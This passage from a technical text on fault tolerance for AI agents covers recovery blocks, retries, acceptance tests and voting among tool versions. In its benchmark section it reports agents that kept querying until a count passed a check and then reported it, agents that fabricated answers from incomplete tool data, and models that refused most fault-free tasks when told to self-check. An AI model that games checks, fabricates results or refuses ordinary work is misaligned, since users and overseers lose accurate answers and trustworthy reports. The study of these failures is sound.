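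Simcox compares two ways of deciding how far back to go. The software can record all exchanges of data and search the record after a failure, or the designer can set the restart points in advance. Simcox prefers the second because the first requires a complex mechanism and can undo more than intended. The argument is even stronger for a language model, since a log of its tool calls doesn't show which earlier results influenced a given sentence. A good restart point is just before a result that many later steps will depend on.

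### What an alternate adds

The primary here is the tool from the previous section's example, which is wrong on 5% of calls. In 1,000 calls, the test catches 60% of its 50 wrong outputs, or 30, and misses 20. If the test raises no false alarms and the alternate is wrong on 10% of the calls it receives, the alternate answers 27 of the 30 rejected calls correctly and 3 wrongly. If the test also catches 60% of those 3 wrong answers, it misses 1.2 on average, and the other 1.8 calls end without an answer. Of the 998.2 answers delivered, 21.2 are wrong, or 2.1%.

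The 10% figure is probably too low, because the alternate only receives calls on which the primary failed, and inputs that are difficult for one program are often difficult for another. Simcox reports an experiment with 16 student programs for managing parcel deliveries. Researchers measured how reliable each program was on 50 inputs, combined the programs at random into 50 groups of three, and compared the predicted reliability of each group with its results on 50 other inputs. Only the recovery-block models that allowed for programs failing on the same inputs matched the results. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the alternate is wrong on half of the rejected calls.

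| Per 1,000 calls | No alternate | Alternate wrong on 10% of rejected calls | Alternate wrong on 50% of rejected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the primary | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong answers from the primary that pass | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Right answers from the alternate | – | 27 | 15 |
| Wrong answers from the alternate that pass | – | 1.2 | 6 |
| No answer | 30 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Share of delivered answers that are wrong | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

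The alternate gives the agent 27 or 15 right answers where it would otherwise have had none, but it does not make the delivered answers more reliable. Even a perfect alternate would leave the 20 wrong outputs that the test missed, so with this test the error rate cannot fall below 2%. A test with 90% coverage would reduce the rates in the last two columns to 0.5% and 0.7%.

In general, with w for the share of wrong outputs from the primary, c for the test's coverage and v for the share of rejected calls on which the alternate is wrong, the share of delivered answers that are wrong is

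w(1 − c)(1 + cv) / (1 − wc²v).

The formula assumes that the test has the same coverage for both tools and raises no false alarms. If the alternate returns the same wrong value as the primary, the test rejects it again, so an identical wrong answer is less dangerous here than a different wrong answer. False alarms have little effect in this example. At a false alarm rate of 3%, the test also sends 28.5 correct outputs to the alternate, and if the alternate is wrong on 10% of all the calls it receives, the error rate rises from 2.1% to 2.2%.

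Answers from the alternate are less reliable than answers overall. In the last column, 6 of the 21 that pass (29%) are wrong. The software should therefore mark answers from the alternate so that the agent, or the person reading its report, can recognize them.

If its test is bad enough, a recovery block delivers a right answer less often than the primary program would without any test. Simcox gives a formula for two programs that fail independently and equally often, with a test that is as likely to accept a wrong result as to reject a right one. If both programs are wrong 5% of the time, the recovery block does worse than the primary alone once the test errs on more than one result in six.

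### Recovery blocks in a naval control system

*Software Fault Tolerance* (Anderson, Barrett and colleagues, 1985) describes a trial of the method at Newcastle on a realistic system. Professional programmers wrote a naval command and control program of about 8,000 lines, with 14 concurrent activities. It received data from simulated radar, sonar and navigation systems, and an operator used its display to direct helicopter attacks on a submarine. Special hardware saved and restored the program's state.

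The experiment had three phases of 60 runs each. The first was mainly a trial of the recovery mechanism, which the researchers corrected for the second phase and improved again for the third. In the third phase, they also replaced some alternates with versions by inexperienced programmers. They measured the share of potential failures from which the system recovered. Unlike a test's coverage, this share depends on the test, the alternate and the restored state all being good enough.

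Simcox reports recovery from 68%, 53% and 81% of potential failures in the three phases, or about 67% on average. Excluding failures caused by the recovery mechanism itself raises the average to 72%. Ashmore and colleagues report recovery from 165 of 222 potential failures overall, or 74%. The two figures may differ because Simcox averages the phases, whereas a pooled count gives more weight to phases with more failures.

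The average time between failures rose from 0.31 to 0.74 hours, a factor of 2.4. Both times are short, partly because the researchers sped up the simulation when little was happening. The acceptance tests and alternates added an estimated 60% to the application software. The measured overheads were 33% more code, 35% more memory and 40% more running time.

The runs were not repeatable and the recovery mechanism changed between phases, so the figures do not show what caused the improvement in the third phase. They do show that a system can recover from most of its failures even when inexperienced programmers wrote some of the alternates. The recovery mechanism itself also failed at times, and an agent's fallback code could fail too. Because fallback code runs rarely, its faults can stay hidden until it is needed. The agent's designer should therefore trigger it on purpose, for example by making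 the primary return wrong counts in a test environment.

### Asking the same tool differently

An agent often has only one tool for a job. In *Data Diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1986) proposed keeping the program and changing its input. They observed that a fault often causes failures only in special cases, and that some inputs can be written in many logically equivalent forms. After a failed test, the software can therefore rerun the program on a different form of the input. In a 1988 paper of the same title, Ammann and Knight called this a retry block, the counterpart of the recovery block.

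For example, some programs for the number-sequence problem returned 0 or −1 when the first input was larger than the second, and the logarithm test rejects both values. If the software then swaps the inputs, which does not change the correct answer, the same faulty program can return the right length.

The method fails if the new form of the input triggers the same fault. For instance, rotating, shifting or reordering the circle tool's three points produces the same wrong radius.

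*Software Fault Tolerance*, a NASA tutorial (Torres-Pomales, 2000), covers variants in which the program's output needs further processing. The software may have to adjust the output, for example by converting a distance it requested in miles back to kilometres. It can also split the input into parts and combine the answers. Suppose a catalogue silently caps every count at 1,000 and the true total is 1,200. If the software requests separate counts for samples from before and after the cut-off date, it gets 900 and 300, both under the cap, and can add them.

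Agents do something similar when they reword a search query, but two wordings are rarely strictly equivalent. They may retrieve different documents even when the search service is working properly, and the second may have a slightly different meaning. Ashmore and colleagues see the same difficulty in control systems, where an altered input must keep its meaning but differ enough to avoid the fault. Rewording also doesn't help if the agent repeats the mistake. An agent that got the wrong filter name from the documentation will probably use it in every version of the request.

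### Warning the agent or withholding the value

Dip and colleagues compared several responses to a failed check in their counting benchmark. Each of its 36 tasks asks how many of 400 catalogue records meet two or three conditions. Their method, SilentGuard, checks a filtered count by running two more queries, one with a condition reversed and one with that condition removed. The original count and the reversed count must add up to the count with the condition removed. This is a stricter version of the sum test from the previous section, and it works only if every record has a value in the relevant field.

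If the check fails, the software repeats the call once and tests the new result. If that fails too, it hides the count from the agent and accepts only checked counts in the final answer. The table shows the average results for seven open-weight models.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers when there was a fault | Right answers when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
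| Warning to the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Only checked counts accepted, rejected count left visible | 8.8% | 86.3% |
| Only checked counts accepted, rejected count withheld | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The agents reacted to the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They reported the count anyway, probably because the task asked for a number. Letting them decline to give one helped a great deal on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

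Blocking results is better than warning about them only if there is real evidence against them. When another language model judged the results without seeing the extra queries, blocking everything it flagged left 70.8% of the answers wrong. With the extra queries, blocking left 6.1% wrong.

The last two rows suggest that the recovery block's restore step matters for agents too. When the rejected count remained visible, some agents kept querying until a number passed the check, then reported it. The effect was larger in three versions of GPT-5.6, which gave wrong answers in 31.5% to 36.1% of faulty runs with the count visible and in at most 1.4% when the software withheld it. Asking these models to run the check themselves also reduced wrong answers, to 4.5% on average, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. They seem to have refused to answer most of the time. The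 GPT-5.6 runs took place on a company's internal platform, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs.

Withholding did not help the agents find the right count. When counts were withheld, the open-weight models said in 95.8% of faulty runs that the count could not be determined, and their share of right answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some withheld counts were correct, because one of the faults also affected the queries used for checking. If a quarter of all calls are faulty, SilentGuard reduces the share of tasks an agent answers from 90% to 67%, and the share of those answers that are wrong from 24.6% to 3.3%.

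Dip and colleagues also tried an automatic fallback, in which the software recounts by another route. It gave the right count in 57.3% of runs with the kinds of fault they had designed it for. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the software on 216 tasks without a model. The fallback returned 79 right and 102 wrong counts, and marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified. SilentGuard returned 41 right and 53 wrong counts and withheld the rest. All 53 wrong counts came from faults that its check cannot detect, such as a filter that also matches words with the same stem. An alternate's result therefore needs a test suited to the alternate's own mistakes, and passing that test does not justify the label "verified".

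### When an agent has a way to recover

When a check fails, an agent can do more than refuse if it can get the value elsewhere. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents this option in *RITE*. They stopped recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows, each at a chosen tool result. They then inserted the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an error message, and let the agent finish the task. A wrong value might list a user who watches local football videos as interested in blockchain. Only the recorded value was false, so an agent that repeated the original call received the correct one.

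The benchmark has 167 such points, and ten models ran all three variants. Depending on the model, they completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with an error message, and 28% to 40% with the wrong value. On average, a silent error reduced the models' success rate to 42% of its normal level. Every model did better with the error message than with the wrong value, which supports replacing a rejected result with an explicit failure.

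The agents noticed the wrong value in only 21% to 34% of runs. When they noticed it, they succeeded in 65.5% of runs if they called the tool again and 38.7% if they did not. The agents chose whether to repeat the call, so some of this difference may come from easier tasks. Of 147 runs with a repeated call, 87 ended with the right value from the tool and 60 with something that was neither the right value nor the inserted one.

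Zhang and colleagues then instructed three of the models to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to consider whether it needed checking before using it. This instruction, called the State Checker, made the models notice errors and refetch data more often, but task success rose much less. GLM-5.2 more than tripled its rate of refetching, while Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors without completing more tasks. Some agents obtained usable data but still failed. One reconstructed the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then redefined the period in question and picked the wrong comment.

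Early errors did the most damage, although agents noticed them most often. Agents kept 40% of their normal success when the wrong value came early in the workflow and 47% when it came late. The trend fits the idea that a wrong value spreads as the agent works, but only 13 of the 167 points were late.

*RITE* overstates how well refetching will work for many real tools, because its inserted error never repeated. In the counting benchmark, where the error always repeated, sending every call twice did not help. A designer usually doesn't know whether a fault will repeat, but repeating the call once is an easy way to find out, provided the software also tests the second result.

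*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* gives more evidence on withholding. Its 30 tasks use real files, databases and a local web server, and each has a second route to the answer. In one experiment, the fault always affected the same call and only the returned content varied. When the tool returned misleading partial data, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs and found the right one in 42.0%. When it reported the data as unavailable, the figures were 16.0% and 60.5%. Removing the bad data therefore led to more right answers here, but to fewer in the counting benchmark. The likely reason is that these agents could try the second route when the data was unavailable.

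In the main experiment, four agents completed 2,100 runs with a fault. The share of fabricated answers was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, about 19% for both Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Incomplete data was the most dangerous fault, with 38.3% fabricated answers. One agent read half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. But when the system denied access to a file, the agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs.

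The researchers added a monitor that can send the agent's final answer back for one revision. Code checks whether the main values in the answer appear in any tool output, and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question. The monitor also gives advice during a run after an error appears. In an earlier version, a language model judged whether the answer looked fabricated. That version rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 wrong.

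The final version raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. Part of the gain may have come from the monitor's advice, since it ran on a stronger model than any of the agents. The monitor helped least with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The total of 32,000 dollars is the sum of the rows the agent received, so comparing it with the tool's output reveals no error. Such a monitor tests what the agent did with the data, so the designer still needs an acceptance test for the data itself, such as comparing the number of rows with the table's known size.

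### Choosing a response

A designer can combine these responses in a fixed order.

1. If the call may have changed something, the software should neither repeat it nor run an alternate. It should read the current state of the account, calendar or mailbox, and ask a person if that leaves doubt about what happened.
2. If the call only reads data, the software should repeat it once and test the new result. More repeats make sense only for a tool with known temporary faults.
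3. After a second failure, the software should remove the rejected value from the agent's context and try an alternate with a different source or method. If there is none, it can change the part of the request that may have caused the failure. It should test the result and mark where it came from.
4. If no result passes, the software should report an explicit failure and allow the agent to answer that it could not determine the value.
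5. If the task cannot continue without the value, the software should ask a person, showing them the request, the rejected results and the test that failed.

The relative harm of a wrong answer and no answer can justify leaving out the third step. Let L be the harm from a wrong answer and n the harm from giving no answer. The alternate's answer is worth using if its probability of being wrong times L is less than n. In the example with 60% coverage, when the alternate was wrong on 10% of the rejected calls, about 4% of its accepted answers were wrong. Those answers are worth using unless a wrong answer does more than about 23 times as much harm as no answer. For the alternate that was wrong on half of the rejected calls, the limit is only 3.5 times.

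The same comparison applies to withholding a value when there is no alternate and the test raises false alarms. If only about half of the alarms are real, as in the previous section, withholding is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least about twice as harmful as no answer. For less serious mistakes, the software can release the value with a warning, as SilentGuard does when the failed check is based on patterns learned from earlier responses. Asking a person is worthwhile when the effort matters less than the harm expected from the best other option, which is more likely for a payment than for a count of soil samples.

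## Running several versions and voting

A recovery block depends on its acceptance test, and a good test isn't possible for some tool calls. For example, no simple rule separates right answers from wrong ones when a tool sorts expenses into tax categories. The software can instead send every request to several versions of the tool and compare their answers.

### One specification, separate teams

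Avižienis and Chen proposed this method, N-version programming, in 1977. N teams write versions from the same specification without contact with each other. The designers also agree on cross-check points, where every version must output a value for comparison. All versions run on the same input, and a small program called the voter compares the results and passes on the majority result.

Teams that never meet can still influence each other through their questions about the specification. Knight and Leveson answered their students' questions only by email, and sent the answer to everyone if a question revealed a general flaw. This is hard to keep up when a poor specification prompts many questions. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports an average of 150 questions per team in one NASA experiment and 11 in a later one on flight control. At Boeing, according to Ashmore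 and colleagues, the teams on a project that led to the 777 asked so many questions that they could no longer count as independent. The 777's flight computers get most of their diversity from different processors and compilers.

### The calculation under independence

Suppose three versions fail independently, each on a share p of the inputs. Exactly two are wrong with a probability of 3p²(1 − p), and all three with a probability of p³. The sum is

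3p² − 2p³.

If three versions fail independently, each 10% of the time, the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. The figure can be lower because two wrong versions only win the vote if they give the same wrong answer. Wrong versions of the circle tool always agree, since "true" and "false" are the only possible answers. Two independent wrong counts of soil samples would seldom match, so the vote would usually end without a majority.

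Voting helps more as the versions become more accurate. When each version is wrong 10% of the time, voting reduces wrong answers by a factor of at least 3.6, and when each is wrong 1% of the time, by a factor of at least 34. If each version is wrong half the time, a vote on a true-or-false question is no better than a single version.

Such figures led some engineers to argue that each version could be less reliable than a program running alone. Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion that hobbyists could supply the versions by mail order. The argument holds only if the versions fail independently, an assumption their experiment refuted.

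### Detecting a disagreement or outvoting it

Comparing two versions can reveal an error, but not which version to trust. With three versions, a vote can decide. The table compares these two uses for 1,000 requests, again with independent versions that are each wrong 10% of the time. It assumes the worst case, in which wrong versions always give the same wrong answer.

| Arrangement | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
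|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Two versions, stop if they disagree | 810 | 10 | 180 |
| Three versions, the majority decides | 972 | 28 | 0 |
| Three versions, stop unless all agree | 729 | 1 | 270 |

Stopping when two versions disagree is safer than taking a majority vote among three. Three versions form three pairs, and any pair that gives the same wrong answer can outvote the third version, so voting returns up to three times as many wrong answers as requiring two versions to agree. But voting also answers the 180 requests on which the two versions would have stopped.

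If 180 stops are too many, the software can call the third version for those requests only. This gives the same answers as a vote among three and averages 2.18 calls per request instead of 3. It also raises the number of wrong answers back to 28.

Bishop applies the same formula to whole programs instead of single inputs, and calls this a gambling argument. If each program has a 90% chance of containing no faults, there is a 97% chance that at least two of three programs are faultless, and a 99% chance that at least one of two is. Two faultless programs outvote the third whenever it fails, so the argument holds even if failures on individual inputs are not independent. It gives little support to voting among language models, because no current model is free of faults.

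### When stopping is safe

On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, the movable parts of the wing that add lift at low speed. If their outputs differ by more than a threshold, the system disconnects after a preset delay. Knight and Leveson explain that detecting a failure is enough here because the crew has backup procedures for flying and landing safely. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. A red signal delays a train, which is safer than letting it proceed on a majority vote that could be wrong.

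Other systems have to keep working after a disagreement. Each flight control computer on the Airbus A320 runs a control program and a different monitoring program. If their outputs differ by more than a threshold for a set time, that computer drops out and another takes over. The aircraft has two types of computer from different makers. Ashmore and colleagues describe a case in which the air conditioning failed, and then both computers of one type failed because they contained a component that could not tolerate the heat. The other type kept control of the aircraft.

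A China Airlines A330 had less backup when it landed in Taipei on 14 June 2020. Its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues, citing the official investigation, add that the software had completed more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another such failure.

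Before choosing between two versions and three, an agent's designer therefore has to decide what will happen when the versions disagree. An agent counting soil samples can safely return "not available". But if an agent has already cancelled a customer's old insurance and is comparing quotes for the new one, stopping leaves the customer uninsured.

The software should record disagreements even when a vote settles them. If two versions share a fault and outvote the correct one, a log that lists only outvoted versions will list only the correct one. Bishop compares two studies. In one, researchers examined all three programs after any difference and found 31 of 33 faults. The other counted a fault only when a majority exposed it, and found 123 of 270. Bishop thinks the difference in procedure may explain part of the gap.

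### Exact or tolerant comparison

Two correct currency tools may return 108.20 and 108.21 dollars because they round at different steps. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) describes two definitions of agreement that aircraft designers use. All outputs must either match bit for bit or lie within some threshold of each other. Exact comparison suits order numbers and counts from the same database, where a difference of one is an error. Measurements, prices from different moments and results of long calculations need a tolerance.

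A tolerance makes answers harder to group. With a tolerance of 0.5, 10.0 matches 10.4 and 10.4 matches 10.8, but 10.0 does not match 10.8. The voter that Hitt and Mulcare describe avoids this problem by choosing the middle of three values and comparing each input with it. If three services return exchange rates of 1.08, 1.09 and 10.8, the middle value is 1.09, while the average would be 4.32.

In that design, a channel counts as faulty only if it stays too far from the middle value for a given number of consecutive readings. Strict limits cause more false alarms, while loose ones delay the response to a real fault. An agent usually requests a value only once, so it cannot check whether a difference persists, and its false alarms and missed errors depend only on how large a difference it tolerates.

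Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, show how a tolerance can also keep a voter from returning the right answer. Five versions return 3.4, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.3, and the voter treats them all as equal because its tolerance is slightly more than 0.1. If the correct result is 3.5, give or take 0.1, only 3.4 is acceptable. A voter that picks one of the five at random has a one in five chance of returning 3.4, and one that takes the middle value returns 3.3.

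### Voting on the whole answer or on its parts

Suppose an account holds €1,000 and three bills, A, B and C, are due at €500 each. One model proposes paying A and B, another A and C, and the third B and C. Each proposal is affordable. But if the software counts the votes for each bill separately, every bill gets two votes out of three, and the agent pays €1,500.

Bishop describes the same danger in railway signalling, where stopping either of two trains and letting the other pass may be equally acceptable. The voter has to choose a consistent set of outputs, so it must treat related values as one answer. In the bills example, no two complete answers match, but the software can test each one against the balance and choose one that passes.

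If the parts of an output don't depend on each other, voting on each part separately works better than voting on the whole output. When three tools read the date, supplier and amount from an invoice and each misreads a different field, no two complete records match, but every field still has a correct majority.

### Majority, plurality and weights

If five versions return A, A, B, C and D, no answer has a majority. Plurality voting, known as consensus voting in the software reliability literature, chooses A. *Software reliability through fault-avoidance and fault-tolerance*, a comparison based on twenty versions, finds it usually preferable to simple majority voting, since correlated failures leave the voter with fewer distinct answers. Kim and colleagues state that it is never less reliable than majority voting, but they count a missing answer as a failure, just like a wrong one. An agent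 that can decline to answer has good reason to do so in the example above, because if only one answer can be right, at least three of the five versions are wrong.

A designer who knows how reliable each version is can give the better ones more weight. Leung's method, maximum likelihood voting, calculates which answer is most likely to be right. Let pᵢ be the probability that version i is right and r the number of possible answers. The method assumes that the versions fail independently, that only one answer is right, and that a failing version is equally likely to return any of the wrong ones. The score of an answer is then the product of these factors, one for each version:

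- pᵢ if version i returned this answer
- (1 − pᵢ)/(r − 1) if it returned another

The answer with the highest score wins. The probability that it is right is its score divided by the sum of the scores of all r possible answers.

Suppose a circle tool that is right 95% of the time returns "true", and two tools that are right 60% of the time return "false". The score for "true" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and for "false" it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The circle tool's answer therefore outweighs the other two, with an 89% probability of being right.

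With ten possible answers instead of two, the good tool's answer scores 0.95 × (0.4/9)², or about 0.0019, and the other two tools' shared answer scores (0.05/9) × 0.6², or 0.0020. The weaker tools now win narrowly, because two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same one of nine wrong answers. But if both weaker tools run on models that misread the question in the same way, they are likely to give the same wrong answer, and the formula gives far too much weight to their agreement.

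Kim and colleagues tested the method on twenty versions of an avionics program, taken at an early stage so that failures would be frequent. They estimated each version's reliability on 500 random inputs, where failure rates ranged from 0.4% to 63%. They then tested groups of three, five and seven versions on another 500 inputs. Weighted voting usually did at least as well as the best version in the group. Majority and plurality voting usually did worse than the best version, especially in small groups.

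There were exceptions, such as a group of five in which one version was right on all 500 inputs, but the majority vote was right on only 449, the weighted vote on 467 and the plurality vote on 475. If one tool is much better than the others, voting among them all can give worse results than using that tool alone. When all versions are equally reliable and do better than random guessing, the weighted vote chooses the plurality answer.

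Leung also proposed a variant that returns an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct exceeds a threshold, and otherwise warns the user. This suits an agent better than always choosing a winner, but the estimate is too high when versions share mistakes.

### Voting first, testing second

A consensus recovery block combines a vote with an acceptance test. If the versions agree, the software uses their answer. If the vote fails, it tests their outputs one after another and uses the first that passes.

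If three independent versions are each wrong on 10% of 1,000 requests, and this time their wrong answers never match, the vote gives 972 right answers and fails on 28 requests. Only one version is right on 27 of these, and none is right on the other. If the acceptance test catches 60% of wrong outputs, raises no false alarms and checks the outputs in random order, the consensus recovery block adds about 18 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

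Without the test, the agent would have given no wrong answers and left 28 requests unanswered. Under a stricter rule, the software uses an output only when it is the only one of the three to pass. This adds about 10 right answers and 0.4 wrong ones, and leaves about 18 requests unanswered.

In theory, a consensus recovery block is more reliable than either voting or a recovery block alone if the versions fail independently and never give identical wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where failures were correlated, weighted voting did about as well as the consensus recovery block or better in groups of three versions, but its advantage shrank in larger groups. Their acceptance test was another of the twenty versions, so it could share faults with the programs it tested.

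The consensus recovery block never tests an answer that wins the vote, so identical wrong answers pass unexamined. If a quick test is available, the software should run it on the winner too. Another scheme, acceptance voting, tests every output first and lets only those that pass into the vote.

### Correct programs that disagree

Suppose the smallest circle around three points has a radius of exactly 6 and the limit is also 6. One version computes 5.9999999999 and returns "true". Another does the same calculation in a different order, gets 6.0000000001 and returns "false". Both radii are correct apart from rounding error, but the answers are opposite, and a numerical tolerance cannot reconcile them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) named this problem in *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software*.

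Rounding the radius before comparing it with the limit only moves the problem to other values. If both versions round to three decimal places, they can still disagree when the true radius is 6.0005, because one may compute 6.0004999999, which rounds to 6.000 and passes, while the other computes 6.0005000001, which rounds to 6.001 and fails. Knight and Leveson gave all their students the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision, after small differences in an earlier experiment had looked like failures. Such a function makes false disagreements less common but cannot rule them out. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), a comment on the recent experiments with coding agents, still lists imprecise arithmetic among the method's practical problems.

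The versions can avoid contradicting each other if they first agree on the radius and then each compare the agreed value with the limit. This requires a cross-check point before the decision, which restricts how the teams can solve the problem. For example, a version that tests whether three discs of radius 6 around the points overlap never computes the radius, so it would have no value to cross-check.

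Many industrial systems can do without this step. According to Bishop, railway interlocking works with values such as "signal on" and "signal off", which need no rounding. In a borderline case, a reactor protection system may safely either shut the reactor down or leave it running, and new measurements soon resolve the uncertainty. An agent that checks only once whether a parcel weighs less than a 20-kilogram limit gets no new measurements, so its tools should return the weight as well as the verdict. If one tool computes 19.999 and the other 20.001, the software can treat the case as borderline and follow a rule set by the designer, such as choosing the higher postage.

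### Comparing the answers of an agent's tools

Before it compares two answers, the software has to convert them to a common form.

| First answer | Second answer | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 3.11 miles | Convert both to metres and allow for rounding |
| 2026-04-03 | 3 April 2026 | Compare them as dates |
| 2026-04-03 | 03/04/2026 | Find out which date format the second tool uses, and don't guess |
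| Müller, Jürgen | Juergen Mueller | Unify order and spelling, then compare a customer number if there is one |

The conversion code handles every answer, so a fault in it affects all versions. If two tools both return 03/04/2026 for 3 April and the code reads it as 4 March, the converted answers match but are wrong. Too much conversion can also hide a real difference. For example, rounding to the nearest thousand makes invoices of €1,200 and €1,400 equal.

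Some questions have several right answers. If two models search for a flight from Oslo to Rome under €200, they may find different flights that both meet the request. The designer can often narrow the question until only one answer is right, for instance by asking for the cheapest flight and, if prices are equal, the earliest. Otherwise, the software should test each flight against the request instead of comparing the flights with each other.

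Comparing the values behind a conclusion can also reveal errors that don't change the conclusion. Suppose a shop grants a refund if the customer bought the item in the last 30 days, the item is defective, or the customer has a premium account. Two tools check the rule, and one has the wrong purchase date. For a premium customer, both return "refund", so the error stays hidden until a customer without such an account asks. If the tools return all three conditions, the comparison finds the wrong date at once. Bishop calls the hiding of such errors "error masking" and notes that the launch interceptor program has many such "or" rules. Of the 241 values that Knight and Leveson compared, only the launch decision is a true output, and the other 240 are intermediate. An agent's designer should choose a few values that any sound method has to produce, such as the purchase date, so that the tools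 can still work differently.

When models act as the versions, the software should collect all their answers before it shows any of them to another model. A model given another model's answer may copy it, and its agreement then adds no evidence. Each model should also work from the user's original request, because a summary written by the first model can pass on any mistake that model made in interpreting the request. If the user clarifies the request, every model needs the clarification, as Knight and Leveson's students all received the corrections to their specification.

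The versions should only propose actions, and the software should carry out the chosen one. Like fallback code, the comparison needs testing. Hitt and Mulcare describe how an aircraft's preflight self-test deliberately triggers comparators that rarely respond in normal operation, to find hidden defects. An agent's designer can replace one version's answer with a wrong one and check that the software stops or outvotes it.

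## Calculating how often versions fail together

If two versions of the circle tool are each wrong on 0.6% of requests and fail independently, both are wrong on 0.6% of 0.6%, or about one request in 28,000. The voting figures in the previous section use the same kind of multiplication. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it usually underestimates how often versions fail together, even if the programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others.

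### The difficulty of an input

Suppose a large number of programmers each write a version from the same specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of these versions that fail on x, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Eckhardt and Lee called θ(x) the intensity of coincident errors, but later authors call it the difficulty function. The programmers can be imaginary, in which case θ(x) describes what would happen if many teams repeated the project.

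Mistakenly computing the circle through all three points causes no failure for (0,0), (6,0) and (3,9), so θ is close to zero for that input. It does cause a failure for (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) with a limit of 6. If half of all programmers make this mistake, θ is 0.5 for the second input, although any single version either always fails on it or never does. Difficulty therefore depends on the programmers as well as the input. Adding a drawing of a flat triangle to the specification would probably reduce θ for the second input.

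The figures in this example are invented. On 1% of requests, the mistake matters and θ is 0.5. On the other 99%, θ is 0.001 because of other occasional mistakes.

### From difficulty to joint failure

The derivation takes four steps.

1. A randomly drawn version fails on a random request with probability p, which is the average of θ over all requests, or E[θ]. Here p = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599.
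2. For one fixed input x, two separately drawn versions both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Multiplying is correct here because the draw of the first version has no influence on the draw of the second.
3. For a random request, the probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over all requests, or E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ is defined as E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Since E[θ] is p, it follows that

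P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than p² predicts. In the example, E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.0025, which is about 70 times p².

This is surprising because the second step assumes that the teams are perfectly separate, with no copied code or shared discussions. The versions are connected only because they receive the same request. When one version fails, the request is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. In 100,000 requests, the first version fails 599 times, and 500 of those failures are on hard requests. The second version fails on half of those 500 and on almost none of the other 99. Its probability of failing is therefore 0.42 when the first has failed, compared with 0.006 for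 an arbitrary request.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins that each land tails with a probability of 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails with a probability of 0.26 instead of 0.25. The effect is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. It depends on how much difficulty varies, not on how often versions fail. Versions with a difficulty of 0.00599 on every input would be as reliable as those in the example, but their failures would be independent.

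| Wrong results per 100,000 requests | Difficulty as in the example | Same difficulty everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 599 | 599 |
| Both of two versions | 250 | 3.6 |
| At least two of three versions | 500 | 10.7 |
| All three versions | 125 | 0.02 |

### When voting makes things worse

For a vote among three versions, the formula from the previous section applies to each input separately, with θ in place of p. On the hard requests in the example, the vote fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³ = 0.5, the same as a single version. Voting therefore removes nearly all of the 99 failures on easy requests but, on average, none of the 500 on hard ones. The overall failure rate falls only from 0.0060 to 0.0050, whereas it would fall to 0.0001 if the versions failed independently.

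Stopping when two versions disagree works better here. It leaves 250 wrong answers per 100,000 requests, half as many as the vote, and causes about 700 stops.

On inputs where θ is above 0.5, most versions are wrong and outvote the correct ones.

| Difficulty of the input | One version wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
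| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Adding versions pushes the result further in the same direction. With a very large number of them, the vote is right on every input with θ below 0.5, wrong on every input with θ above 0.5, and wrong half the time where θ is exactly 0.5. In the example, three versions already come very close to that limit, so a fourth and fifth would add almost nothing.

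Now suppose 70% of versions fail on the hard requests. A single version fails on 700 of them and on 99 easy ones, while the vote fails on 784, so voting still helps slightly. But if programmers become more careful and fail on only one easy request in 10,000, a single version has about 710 failures and the vote still has 784. Voting now makes the result worse, even though each version is right on more than 99% of requests. If versions failed independently, voting would help whenever p is below 0.5, but when failures are correlated, as they are here, a low average failure rate doesn't guarantee that voting helps.

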